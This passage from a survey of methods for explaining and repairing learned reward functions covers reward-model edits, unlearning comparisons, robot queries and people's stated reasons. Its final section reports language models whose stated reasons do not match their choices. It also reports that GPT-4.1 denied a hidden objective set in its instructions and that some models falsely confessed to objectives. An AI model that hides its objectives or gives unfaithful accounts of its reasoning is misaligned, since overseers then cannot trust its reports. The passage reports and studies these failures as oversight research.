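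People differ from both models in several ways. Few people would study 800 pairs, and they would not be given 46 precomputed features. People can compare only a few features at once, so short trajectories may help them even though they did not help the network. People also have expectations, such as that rescuing someone is good, which could help them guess the reward or make them miss an error in it. In Lage and colleagues' policy summary experiments, programs predicted an agent's actions far better than people given the same kinds of summary.

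The network can therefore show that the explanations contain usable information about the reward, but not that a person would extract it. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested only one learned reward in one environment. Wehner's thesis describes a possible cycle in which a person spots an error in an explanation and corrects it with new demonstrations, but the experiments did not include any correction.

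### Editing a response to test an explanation

Text is easier to change than a trajectory, because an editor can add a sentence to a response without finding a sequence of actions that leads there. Jiang and colleagues made such edits along a fixed list of 15 attributes. RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, has no fixed list and also uses the edits to train the explainer, the language model that writes the explanations. The training has five steps:

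1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them. Each explanation is a list of short statements, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."
2. For 4,000 pairs, the explainer generates four sets of candidate statements each.
3. A separate language model checks that the behaviour in a statement is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and weaker or absent in the other. It then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
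4. The reward model scores the edited responses. A statement passes if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
5. The explainer trains on the outcome with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the statements that passed more probable and the others less probable.

After training, the explainer can describe a new pair in one go, without any edits.

One of the paper's examples uses the question "Why can cattle fly?" to test the claim that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. The lower-scoring response began with facts about cattle and included a muddled sentence about wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scoring response began with a clear denial, and moving that denial to the end lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

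The second edit is better evidence because it changed mainly the order. The first edit also corrected a confused answer, so the reward model may have responded to the correction.

### How often the explanations passed

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three statements per pair. They compared it with Jiang and colleagues' method and with GPT-4o. In a second test, a language model read one statement and both responses, then picked the response that fitted the statement better. The table gives results for the smallest explainer, which has 4 billion parameters.

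| Reward model | Test | Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Explainer after step 1 | Explainer after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Both edits passed | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| FsfairX | Picked the higher-scoring response | 74% | 75% | 74% | 92% |
| Skywork | Both edits passed | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| Skywork | Picked the higher-scoring response | 72% | 79% | 61% | 86% |
| RM-Mistral | Both edits passed | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |
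| RM-Mistral | Picked the higher-scoring response | 74% | 77% | 78% | 87% |

Training on the edits improved the explainer for every reward model, and a small model outperformed the much larger one that had taught it. Repeating the training on RM-Mistral with three random seeds gave similar results, averaging 6 percentage points above GPT-4o in the edit test.

The two tests measure different things. For FsfairX, 92% of the statements pointed to the response with the higher score, but only 48% passed both edits. A statement can describe a real difference between two responses without giving the reason for the difference in score. A reader could not tell which statements belonged to the 48% without running the edits.

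The threshold for passing is also low, since any movement in the right direction counts. In another example, removing an invitation to clarify the question lowered the score by only 0.31, and the statement passed. An edit with no systematic effect should move the score in the right direction about half the time. Some of GPT-4o's pass rates for single edits were below half in both directions, so some statements probably also count as failures because the edit made no difference or did not work.

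### From explanations to a less biased reward model

To find biases in RM-Mistral, He and colleagues started with 50 pairs of responses. They kept only statements that passed both edits and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 merged these into six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, adding related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

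Assertive wording and stated uncertainty are near opposites. Nadaf also found two nearly opposite directions that raised Skywork-Reward's score. A general list can contain opposites because each statement describes what helped in particular pairs.

For each bias, they had GPT-4o add the behaviour to the rejected response in 500 pairs. A second call to GPT-4o discarded pairs in which the preferred response was no longer clearly better or also showed the bias. For RM-Mistral, this left 775 of the 3,000 pairs. They trained the reward model on these and an equal number of ordinary pairs. To separate the effect of the edits from that of extra training, they also trained a copy on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks that test reward models for biases.

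| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

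On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of each gain. The edited pairs contributed most on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral. They made little difference to Skywork, which was the least biased at the start. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork.

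The repair needed almost no new human input because language models chose the biases, wrote the edits and checked the data, so no person confirmed that the six behaviours were faults. Precise statements of uncertainty, for example, are often useful, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already tend to give lower scores to correct answers that open with an expression of uncertainty. Training against stated uncertainty could make this worse, although the edited pairs only teach that a worse answer remains worse when it expresses uncertainty.

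### Tracing a bad response to its training data

A counterfactual can also concern the training data, such as whether the score would have been different if the reward model had never seen certain comparisons. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues based a repair method on this question. The method looks for comparisons whose weighted average matches the features of a bad response. Because the reward model's last step is linear, the response's score is the same weighted average of the score gaps between the preferred and rejected responses. If two comparisons have gaps of 3 and 1 points and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the bad response scores (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 1) = 2.4.

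This equation would hold for any linear reward on those features, even one learned without either comparison. It shows that the response resembles the comparisons, not that they caused its score. If the data contain a hundred similar comparisons, removing these two may change nothing. Min and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training example more directly.

The repair has two phases. The first runs the reward model's training in reverse on the selected comparisons:

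θ ← θ − α∇L

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, L is the log-likelihood of those comparisons and α is the step size. With enough of these updates, the reward model would score the rejected responses above the chosen ones instead of merely forgetting the comparisons. The second phase trains the language model on the revised reward, but only for prompts that had received bad responses. On the other prompts, a penalty keeps its behaviour close to what it was.

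Liu and colleagues tested this on dialogue and summarisation, with language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the answers. People judged a sample of 50 to set a cutoff score for bad answers, and 24% to 29% of answers fell below it. The method traced these answers to between 2.1% and 2.4% of the comparisons, an average of at least six per bad answer.

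The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers on new prompts over the same model's answers from before reinforcement learning. PPO and ReMax are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model and task | PPO | PPO, then repair | ReMax | ReMax, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, dialogue | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
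| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The repair helped in every case, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation, because the repaired models also received extra training on prompts they had answered badly. Reversing the training on a random 2% of comparisons would have shown how much the choice of comparisons mattered.

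The penalty in the second phase was essential. For the models trained with PPO, GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's answers to the unrepaired model's on 69% to 74% of the original 500 prompts. Without the penalty, this fell to between 32% and 46%, even though the answers to the problem prompts improved further. These figures imply that, without the penalty, GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's answers on only 13% to 29% of the prompts the unrepaired model had answered well. Liu and colleagues warn that the revised reward may be worse for such prompts, so they use it only on the problem ones. They evaluated the language model's answers but not the revised reward model's accuracy, so the results do not show that the reward itself improved.

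### What each explanation lets a developer repair

The two kinds of explanation suit different faults. An explanation by training data is most useful when some of the data are wrong. If labellers clicked the wrong response or somebody planted false labels, the comparisons behind a bad answer may include those errors, and a developer can delete or relabel them. The statements from He and colleagues would show the resulting preference but not where it came from, and new pairs added to correct it would have to outweigh the wrong labels still in the data.

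The main example from Liu and colleagues is a harder case. A model was asked what to wear to an interview at a relaxed coffee shop and suggested leggings and a loose T-shirt. The method traced this to several comparisons, including one where a person asked for comfortable, casual trousers and preferred an answer recommending leggings. That label was reasonable, but the reward model wrongly applied it to an interview. Unlearning the comparison removes correct information about casual clothes. Adding a comparison in which smart clothes beat leggings for an interview would address the mistake directly.

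The approach of He and colleagues adds this kind of comparison, so it can correct a reward model even when all its labels are accurate. It works only if a person or model can describe the fault and write it into a response without changing the response's quality, and only if the behaviour really is a fault. A person could also check the training comparisons behind a bad answer, typically six or seven, before deciding whether to unlearn them, relabel them or add to them. Liu and colleagues' method unlearns them without that review.

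The car learned to ignore dogs from correct recordings, so there are no faulty recordings for it to unlearn. Once an edited scene without the owner exposes the error, a person could correct it by ranking a drive that stops for the lone dog above one that does not.

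## Explanations in words, from the agent and from the person

The explanations in the previous sections describe what an agent has learned, and a person has to find the mistakes. An agent can instead name the feature it has learned least about, so the person knows what to teach next. People can also give reasons for their preferences in words, which tells the agent which of the many differences between two cases made them prefer one.

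### Indifference and inattention look alike

The coffee-cup robot of Merker and colleagues uses four features: how upright the cup is, its height above the table, its distance from the laptop and its distance from people. It can't tell a demonstrator who doesn't care about the laptop from one who was concentrating on the cup, because the paper's model multiplies each feature's weight by the attention it received:

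P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(τ))

Here βᵢ is the attention the person paid to feature i. A weight of 0 with full attention and a weight of 5 with no attention both give a product of 0, so they predict the same demonstrations. Standard methods assume equal attention to every feature, so they treat the laptop as irrelevant.

### Finding the neglected feature

The robot can still work out which features to ask about. For each one, it computes the variance across the n demonstrations:

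σᵢ² = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ (Φᵢ(τⱼ) − Φ̄ᵢ)²

where Φ̄ᵢ is the average. What counts as a high variance differs from feature to feature. The simulated demonstrations that the robot uses for comparison therefore cover every possible combination of optimised features. Merker and colleagues fit one chi-squared distribution to a feature's variances when the simulated demonstrator optimises it, and another to its variances when the demonstrator ignores it.

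Suppose that, over ten demonstrations, the distance to the laptop typically has a standard deviation of 10 cm when people attend to it and 20 cm when they don't (invented figures). With scaled chi-squared distributions, an observed standard deviation of 17 cm favours inattention by about 34 to 1. At 14 cm, the odds favour inattention by only 1.5 to 1, and at 12 cm they favour attention by 4 to 1.

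The robot considers every set of features the person might have neglected, multiplies the likelihoods of the observed variances, and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256.

Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter out irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork on the table. It evaluated each feature separately and kept only those that would commonly lead to a clearly bad result if ignored. The robot will therefore never ask about an unusual concern that the language model discards.

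### The robot's request and the two sets of demonstrations

The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for a demonstration that focuses on it. The learning algorithm assumes that the person's attention differed between the first demonstrations and the new ones. If the neglected feature is the distance to the laptop, it sets β as follows:

| | Cup upright | Height | Distance to people | Distance to laptop |
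|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | High | High | High | Low |
| New demonstrations | Low | Low | Low | High |

It then looks for one set of weights w that fits both groups. The separate attention values matter because someone who concentrates on the laptop may hold the cup less steadily. If the algorithm pooled all the demonstrations, it would treat the unsteady cup as evidence that spilling matters less, and the varied distances in the first demonstrations as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

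Merker and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones. When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, the robot recovered the reward better by asking about the feature the variance test picked out than by asking about random features. Its results came close to those of a robot that knew the neglected feature from the start. The advantage varied when the demonstrations neglected two features.

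Neglecting a feature did not always lead to a bad reward. When the simulated person ignored the cup's height, the robot's behaviour was already good, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay close to the table.

### A user study with a real arm

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. In the unguided condition, they heard only a general request for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, the arm first performed the task according to its current reward. In the explanation condition, the request named the neglected feature. An experimenter read the robot's lines aloud.

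Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. The neglected feature was the distance to people in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other. The researchers learned a reward from the new demonstrations combined with a fixed set of initial ones. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that scored highest under the learned reward, scaled so that 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

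| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The change in reward was significantly better in the explanation condition than in either of the others (p < 0.001). Workload, time and preference did not differ significantly. Participants moved the same arm through the same task in every condition, so the explanation could change what they thought about but not the physical effort.

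People who preferred the rollout liked having a specific path to repair, while those who preferred the explanation liked being able to concentrate on one thing. But watching the arm was a poor way to find the fault. Merker and colleagues counted which features participants said they had emphasised, once per task, which makes 24 answers per condition:

| Emphasised | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
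|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neglected feature | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| The neglected feature and others | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Only other features | 4 | 9 | 1 |

After a rollout, participants missed the neglected feature in nine of the 24 cases, more often than when they had seen nothing at all.

### Where the improvement came from

The main comparison varied both the explanation and the handling of attention values. Only the explanation condition used separate attention values for the new demonstrations, because the robot had directed people's attention only in that condition. Merker and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, handling attention values the same way in every condition.

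Without the separate values, the demonstrations from the explanation condition changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the unguided ones. When all three conditions used the separate values, the gap narrowed and no difference was significant (p ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition was still slightly ahead. So most of the improvement came from giving the learning algorithm information about what people had attended to, and little came from better demonstrations. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in the demonstrations.

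The explanation changed how people taught. In the task about people, the cup's distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as it did without guidance, which suggests that they took less care with the features the robot had not mentioned. This is why pooling wastes such demonstrations. The spoken request gives the algorithm a good reason to assume that people focused on one feature, whereas in the other conditions it could only guess that they did.

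The wording was also ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to it. Others stayed as far away as they could. In the task about people, the standard deviation of the distance to people was 0.099 after the explanation, compared with 0.022 without guidance, while the average hardly changed. Like a saliency map, the sentence identifies a feature without giving a direction. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

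The study also left out the ambiguity that motivated the method. The researchers told participants all four objectives beforehand, so nobody had reason to be indifferent to the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues propose that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters. If the person said no, they would not have to give any more demonstrations about it.

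### Robots that explain their proposals

Responding to an explanation can also take a person much less effort than giving a demonstration. In a game by Yuan and colleagues, three simulated robot scouts looked for a safe route across a map of 20 by 20 squares while trying to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. Each participant received percentages for the importance of these four goals. The percentages were hidden from the scouts, which started with an estimate of 25% for each goal.

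In every round, each scout proposed a route and the participant accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the scout updated its estimate and chose a new route without proposing again, so participants couldn't steer it by rejecting one route after another.

The scouts interpreted the answers in two steps. The first treats a proposal as more likely to be accepted if it serves the participant's goals. The second assumes that participants know the scouts are learning and choose their answers to teach them. If the scouts' estimate would become θ̂ₘ after a set of answers m, and the true percentages are θ*, the probability of those answers is

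q(m) ∝ exp(−β‖θ̂ₘ − θ*‖²)

where β sets how strongly the participant favours helpful answers. A participant might reject a fairly good route, for example, because accepting it would make the scouts overestimate the importance of time. The first step alone would treat that rejection as evidence that the route was bad. Since the scouts don't know θ*, they approximate it with the estimate from the first step.

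Yuan and colleagues also had the scouts propose the best route under their current estimate rather than the most informative one. This let participants see what the scouts had learned so far. The scouts are usually very unsure about the most informative route, so proposing it could make them look unreliable.

### Better answers, and better understanding

The study compared three groups of 45 people. One saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief explanation of each, for example that the route was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The third saw a full explanation as well, which covered the costs of the plan and how the scouts' estimates had changed. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups.

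The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column shows this correlation as the share of the six pairs of goals that the scouts ranked correctly, assuming no ties.

| Group | Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the true values | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% |
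| Brief explanation | 0.4 | 70% |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 75% |

Both groups with explanations did significantly better than the group without, and the gap had already appeared a quarter of the way through the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

Participants also estimated the scouts' current values. The full explanation led to more accurate estimates than the brief one at the end of the game (p = 0.031), and the brief one led to more accurate estimates than none (p = 0.026). People who saw only proposals understood the scouts no better at the end than at the start.

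The full explanation therefore improved understanding without clearly improving teaching. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may have left participants little attention for the details, or that the answers may have been too coarse to convey what participants had understood. Accepting or rejecting three proposals conveys at most three bits per round, so a participant who knew that the scouts overvalued time by exactly ten points could not tell them that.

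This study is close to the direct test of teaching described in the section on measurement, because the researchers assigned participants values to teach and gave explanations to only some participants. But they did not compare how well the scouts then performed or count reading time as part of the effort. They removed 13 outliers from the 148 participants who passed the attention checks. Trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

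### When the person has the wrong reward

A robot that already knows the intended reward can use explanations to correct a person's understanding of it. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes assume that people who make bad moves are acting sensibly on an incomplete idea of the reward. Their robot infers which incomplete reward the person is most likely using by comparing their moves with those expected under different candidates, then tells them the missing piece that would help most.

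In a 2019 experiment, 26 people filled in a colour version of Sudoku together with a robot. When someone was about to make a move that would leave the puzzle unsolvable, the robot either warned only that they would fail or also told them which rule the move would break. Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning failed the game, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. Several people in the first group said they had not trusted a warning without a reason.

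This shows that a robot's reasons can persuade people, which is useful only if the robot is right. A robot with a faulty learned reward could use the same method to talk people out of correct behaviour. The method also can detect only what is missing from a person's idea of the reward, not rules that the person has imagined.

### Using a person's reason to find the cause

People can also explain their preferences to the agent. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, attaches a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", to a comparison. They use these reasons to solve the problem of the large red box and the small blue one, in which colour and size predict every preference equally well.

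A neural network converts each trajectory τ into a list of numbers, φ(τ). A language model, which stays fixed, converts the description of the task into a list t and the reason into a list ψ. The reward is φ(τ)·t. ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·t and r⊥ = φ⊥·t. Training has three aims:

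- The reason part, r∥, should predict the preference by itself under the Bradley-Terry model.
- The remainder should be equal for the two trajectories, A and B. The penalty for a difference is (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))².
- The reason part should not take over the whole reward, because the remainder may contain other information about the task.

In an invented example, each trajectory has two numbers, the first for size and the second for colour. The reason is (1, 0) and the task is (0.8, 0.6). The network has learned to give 1 for a large cube, 2 for a red one, and 0 otherwise.

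| Cube the robot picks up | Reason part (size) | Remainder (colour) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red (training, preferred) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Small blue (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue (test, should win) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Small red (test) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

This reward gets the training pair right and the test pair wrong. The remainders of the training pair differ by 1.2, so the penalty is 1.44. To remove it, the network has to give red and blue the same number. The large blue cube then scores 0.8 points higher than the small red one.

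A looser version of ReCouPLe only encourages the gap in the reason part to be larger than the gap in the remainder. It suits data in which people have many different reasons and the trajectories also differ in other relevant ways.

### Why the tasks must differ

In the example, the network already places size in the direction of the reason, but the sentence doesn't guarantee this. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, a network that placed colour in that direction would meet all three aims equally well.

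The experiments avoided this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. The reason was the same for both tasks, and only size fits it in both. A network trained on the same comparisons without reasons could learn to favour red for one task and blue for the other. From the reason, the agent learns that the preferences in the two tasks have the same cause, but it still needs varied data to identify that cause.

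### Results with few reasons and on a new task

Hwang and colleagues trained on 1,000 comparisons per task and tested the learned rewards on pairs with the colours swapped. When only some of the training comparisons had reasons, they used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the others. The ReCouPLe rows show the strict version.

| Training data | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
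| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, reasons for 25% of pairs | 78% | 94% |
| Both tasks, reasons for 50% of pairs | 77% | 95% |
| Both tasks, reasons for all pairs | 82% | 94% |

Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs produced most of the improvement, but reasons helped little unless training also stopped other features from explaining the preference. Without the penalty on the remainder, average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%. A related method that scored trajectories against the reason, but did not constrain the rest of the reward, reached only 62% for picking up and 80% for placing.

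In the picking task, 200 comparisons per task with reasons led to higher accuracy than 2,000 without (73% against 69%), but in the placing task they led to slightly lower accuracy (75% against 77%). With four tasks, reasons raised accuracy from 71% to 77% for picking up but lowered it from 91% to 86% for pulling.

The gains were larger with camera images than with lists of object properties. In the four-task version, accuracy for picking up objects with swapped colours rose from 53% to 96%.

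A second experiment tested the network on a task missing from its training data, lifting an object to a goal with no wall. The network had learned from comparisons of attempts to push an object, push it around a wall, and lift it over a wall to a goal. Accuracy on the new task was 55% without reasons, 66% with the strict version of ReCouPLe and 63% with the looser one. Policies trained on the ReCouPLe rewards also succeeded more often. The test had only 100 pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and 66% is still weak when guessing gives 50%.

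No person wrote any of these reasons. In the cube tasks, every comparison had the same sentence as its reason, which a person could have written once for the whole data set. The result for 25% therefore shows that the benefit can spread to comparisons without reasons, but it doesn't show how many sentences people would have to write if their reasons varied. Replacing the sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy slightly, to 87% for picking up and 97% for placing.

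In the second experiment, a program picked each reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward on which the preferred attempt had the largest advantage. People may give reasons that are vague, wrong or incomplete. Someone who prefers the self-driving car to stop for an owner with dogs might say "because it stopped for the pedestrian". That reason is true, but the strict penalty would push the car to treat the dogs as irrelevant, which is the error in R1.

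### When the verdict is right and the reason is wrong

Longer written reasons can train reward models for language. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Training usually rewards these models only for choosing correctly, which they can do half the time by guessing.

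The researchers compared the models' critiques with human ones from a public data set and counted a critique as flawed when it did not match the human one. Even among leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. In one example, a model preferred the right answer about the French Revolution for its structure and called both answers factually correct, while the human critic had found errors in the other one. Some critiques counted as flawed may have given valid reasons that the human critic did not mention.

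Wang and colleagues added a bonus to the training for critiques that match. The model gets 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right one, and up to one point more if the F1 similarity between its main points and the person's exceeds 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's points that the person also made, with recall, the share of the person's points that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

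If the person made two points and the model made three, with one in common, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so there is no bonus. With two in common, F1 is 0.8. Rewarding recall alone encouraged the models to game the measure, probably because a long list of criticisms is likely to include the right ones.

Models trained with this bonus chose more accurately than models trained on the choices alone. But written critiques are expensive, and most preference data sets have none. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the examples with human critiques to predict the bonus, then used it on the rest. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for every example.

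### Writing a reason or judging one

It takes less effort if the model proposes reasons and the person judges them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense them into ten named dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth and the intensity of the action. They then located each dimension in the numerical representation of the options, so that a preference could be expressed as ten weights.

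Participants made 20 choices, between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some saw three statements about what it implied, such as that they liked action. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its level on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The method averaged the feedback on each dimension into a starting estimate, w̄, and fitted the weights w to the choices while penalising their distance from it:

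minimise −log P(choices | w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

Here μ sets how much the feedback counts, and λ keeps the weights from growing too large. Choices that consistently contradict the feedback can still outweigh it.

The table gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy on choices not used in the fitting. Each row comes from a different group of about 150 people per domain.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
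|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones, no feedback | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keep or remove statements, against no feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the level, against no feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions produced the largest gain and required no extra answers from participants. But the random dimensions are a weak baseline. In the film task, the same number of unnamed dimensions, chosen to capture the most variation between options, predicted about as well as the named ones.

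More detailed feedback was not consistently better. Keeping or removing each of three statements conveys at most 3 bits per choice, while rating each on five levels conveys up to 7 bits. The simpler form still improved accuracy more on moral dilemmas. It did not improve accuracy on films, although participants preferred the resulting summaries of their taste. Both forms helped most after a few choices and less as participants made more, so judging reasons can partly replace making further choices.

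None of these studies timed people writing reasons and judging them on the same task. Whole sessions in the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues took a median of 14 minutes for the dilemmas and 10 minutes for films, but these figures combine people who judged statements with people who only made choices. Some invented times show what the comparison depends on. Suppose a comparison takes 5 seconds, writing a reason takes 20 seconds and judging three proposed statements takes 6 seconds:

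| Feedback on 1,000 comparisons | Extra time |
|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes |
| Write a reason for every pair | 333 minutes |
| Write a reason for 25% of pairs | 83 minutes |
| Judge three statements for every pair | 100 minutes |
| Judge three statements for 25% of pairs | 25 minutes |

The comparisons take another 83 minutes. Writing reasons for a quarter of the pairs takes less time than judging statements for all of them if writing takes less than four times as long per pair. If judging statements for a quarter of the pairs is also enough, judging takes much less time than writing.

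A reason written by the person can introduce a feature that nobody had listed, but it usually gives no weight, so it conveys less than exact feedback on an attribution. Judging a statement with a level attached does give a rough weight, but only for features the model already has and displays. In the car example, someone who is shown statements about pedestrians and smooth braking can approve all of them without dogs ever coming up, while someone who writes their own reason can mention dogs if they think of them.

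## Does an approved explanation show that the reward is right?

A person's approval of an explanation shows that the agent will behave as intended only if five premises are true:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what really determines the reward.
2. The person can tell a right explanation from a wrong one.
3. The person and the agent mean the same things by the features, and the features can express the intended reward.
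4. An explanation that is right at the tested states is also right at the others.
5. The agent's behaviour follows its reward function.

If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. Each kind of explanation depends more on some premises than on others.

### Is the explanation faithful?

A list of weights faithfully explains a linear reward because the agent computes the score from those weights. Approximations such as LIME and gradients are less reliable because they can miss a feature that affects the score, though researchers can work out from the formulas when this will happen.

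Researchers have no such formula for a language model's description of its own preferences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, which can give conflicting results.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this difficulty by planting the preferences. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each random weights for five attributes. They trained GPT-4o on 50 choices per character without showing it the weights. The weights implied by its new choices correlated at 0.84 with the planted ones. When the researchers asked the model for its weights, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for a model without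 this training, so common sense does not explain the match. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and compared two points in its training:

| Point in training | Correlation of choices with planted weights | Correlation of reported weights with choices |
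|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Early in training, the model already chose well, but a tester would have learned little from its reported weights about what drove its choices. Its reports later became accurate without any training in reporting. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

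Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to identify which models give accurate reports without reading the reports. They measured which parts of the trained component mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. So far they have shown this only for simple preferences that they planted in the models.

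*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that existing experiments do not establish that models monitor their own internal states. In one type of experiment, models predicted labels derived from their internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. The paper also notes that the models in Plunkett and colleagues' study may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves. Approval requires only an accurate report, whatever its source, but stored knowledge may become outdated when the reward changes, as it does after each round of a method like REVEALE.

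The best evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make and explain two-way decisions about subjects such as patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's decision in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

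NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, that is a gain of 9 out of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision improved accuracy less, even when that model was stronger.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A person might approve of the stated principle, but the model did not follow it.

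Asking for an explanation may also change the decision itself, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). Models can also deny objectives they have or confess to ones they lack. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective that its instructions contained, but reliably admitted it after being trained to acknowledge factual mistakes. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary model falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a possible remedy, an add-on trained across many models with known behaviours to make each one report what it has learned.

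Explanations in words depend most on faithfulness, followed by named concepts, whose labels may not match what the network computes. We can directly test whether either type is faithful by editing a response and checking whether its score changes as the explanation implies, as He and colleagues did.

### Can the person tell a right explanation from a wrong one?

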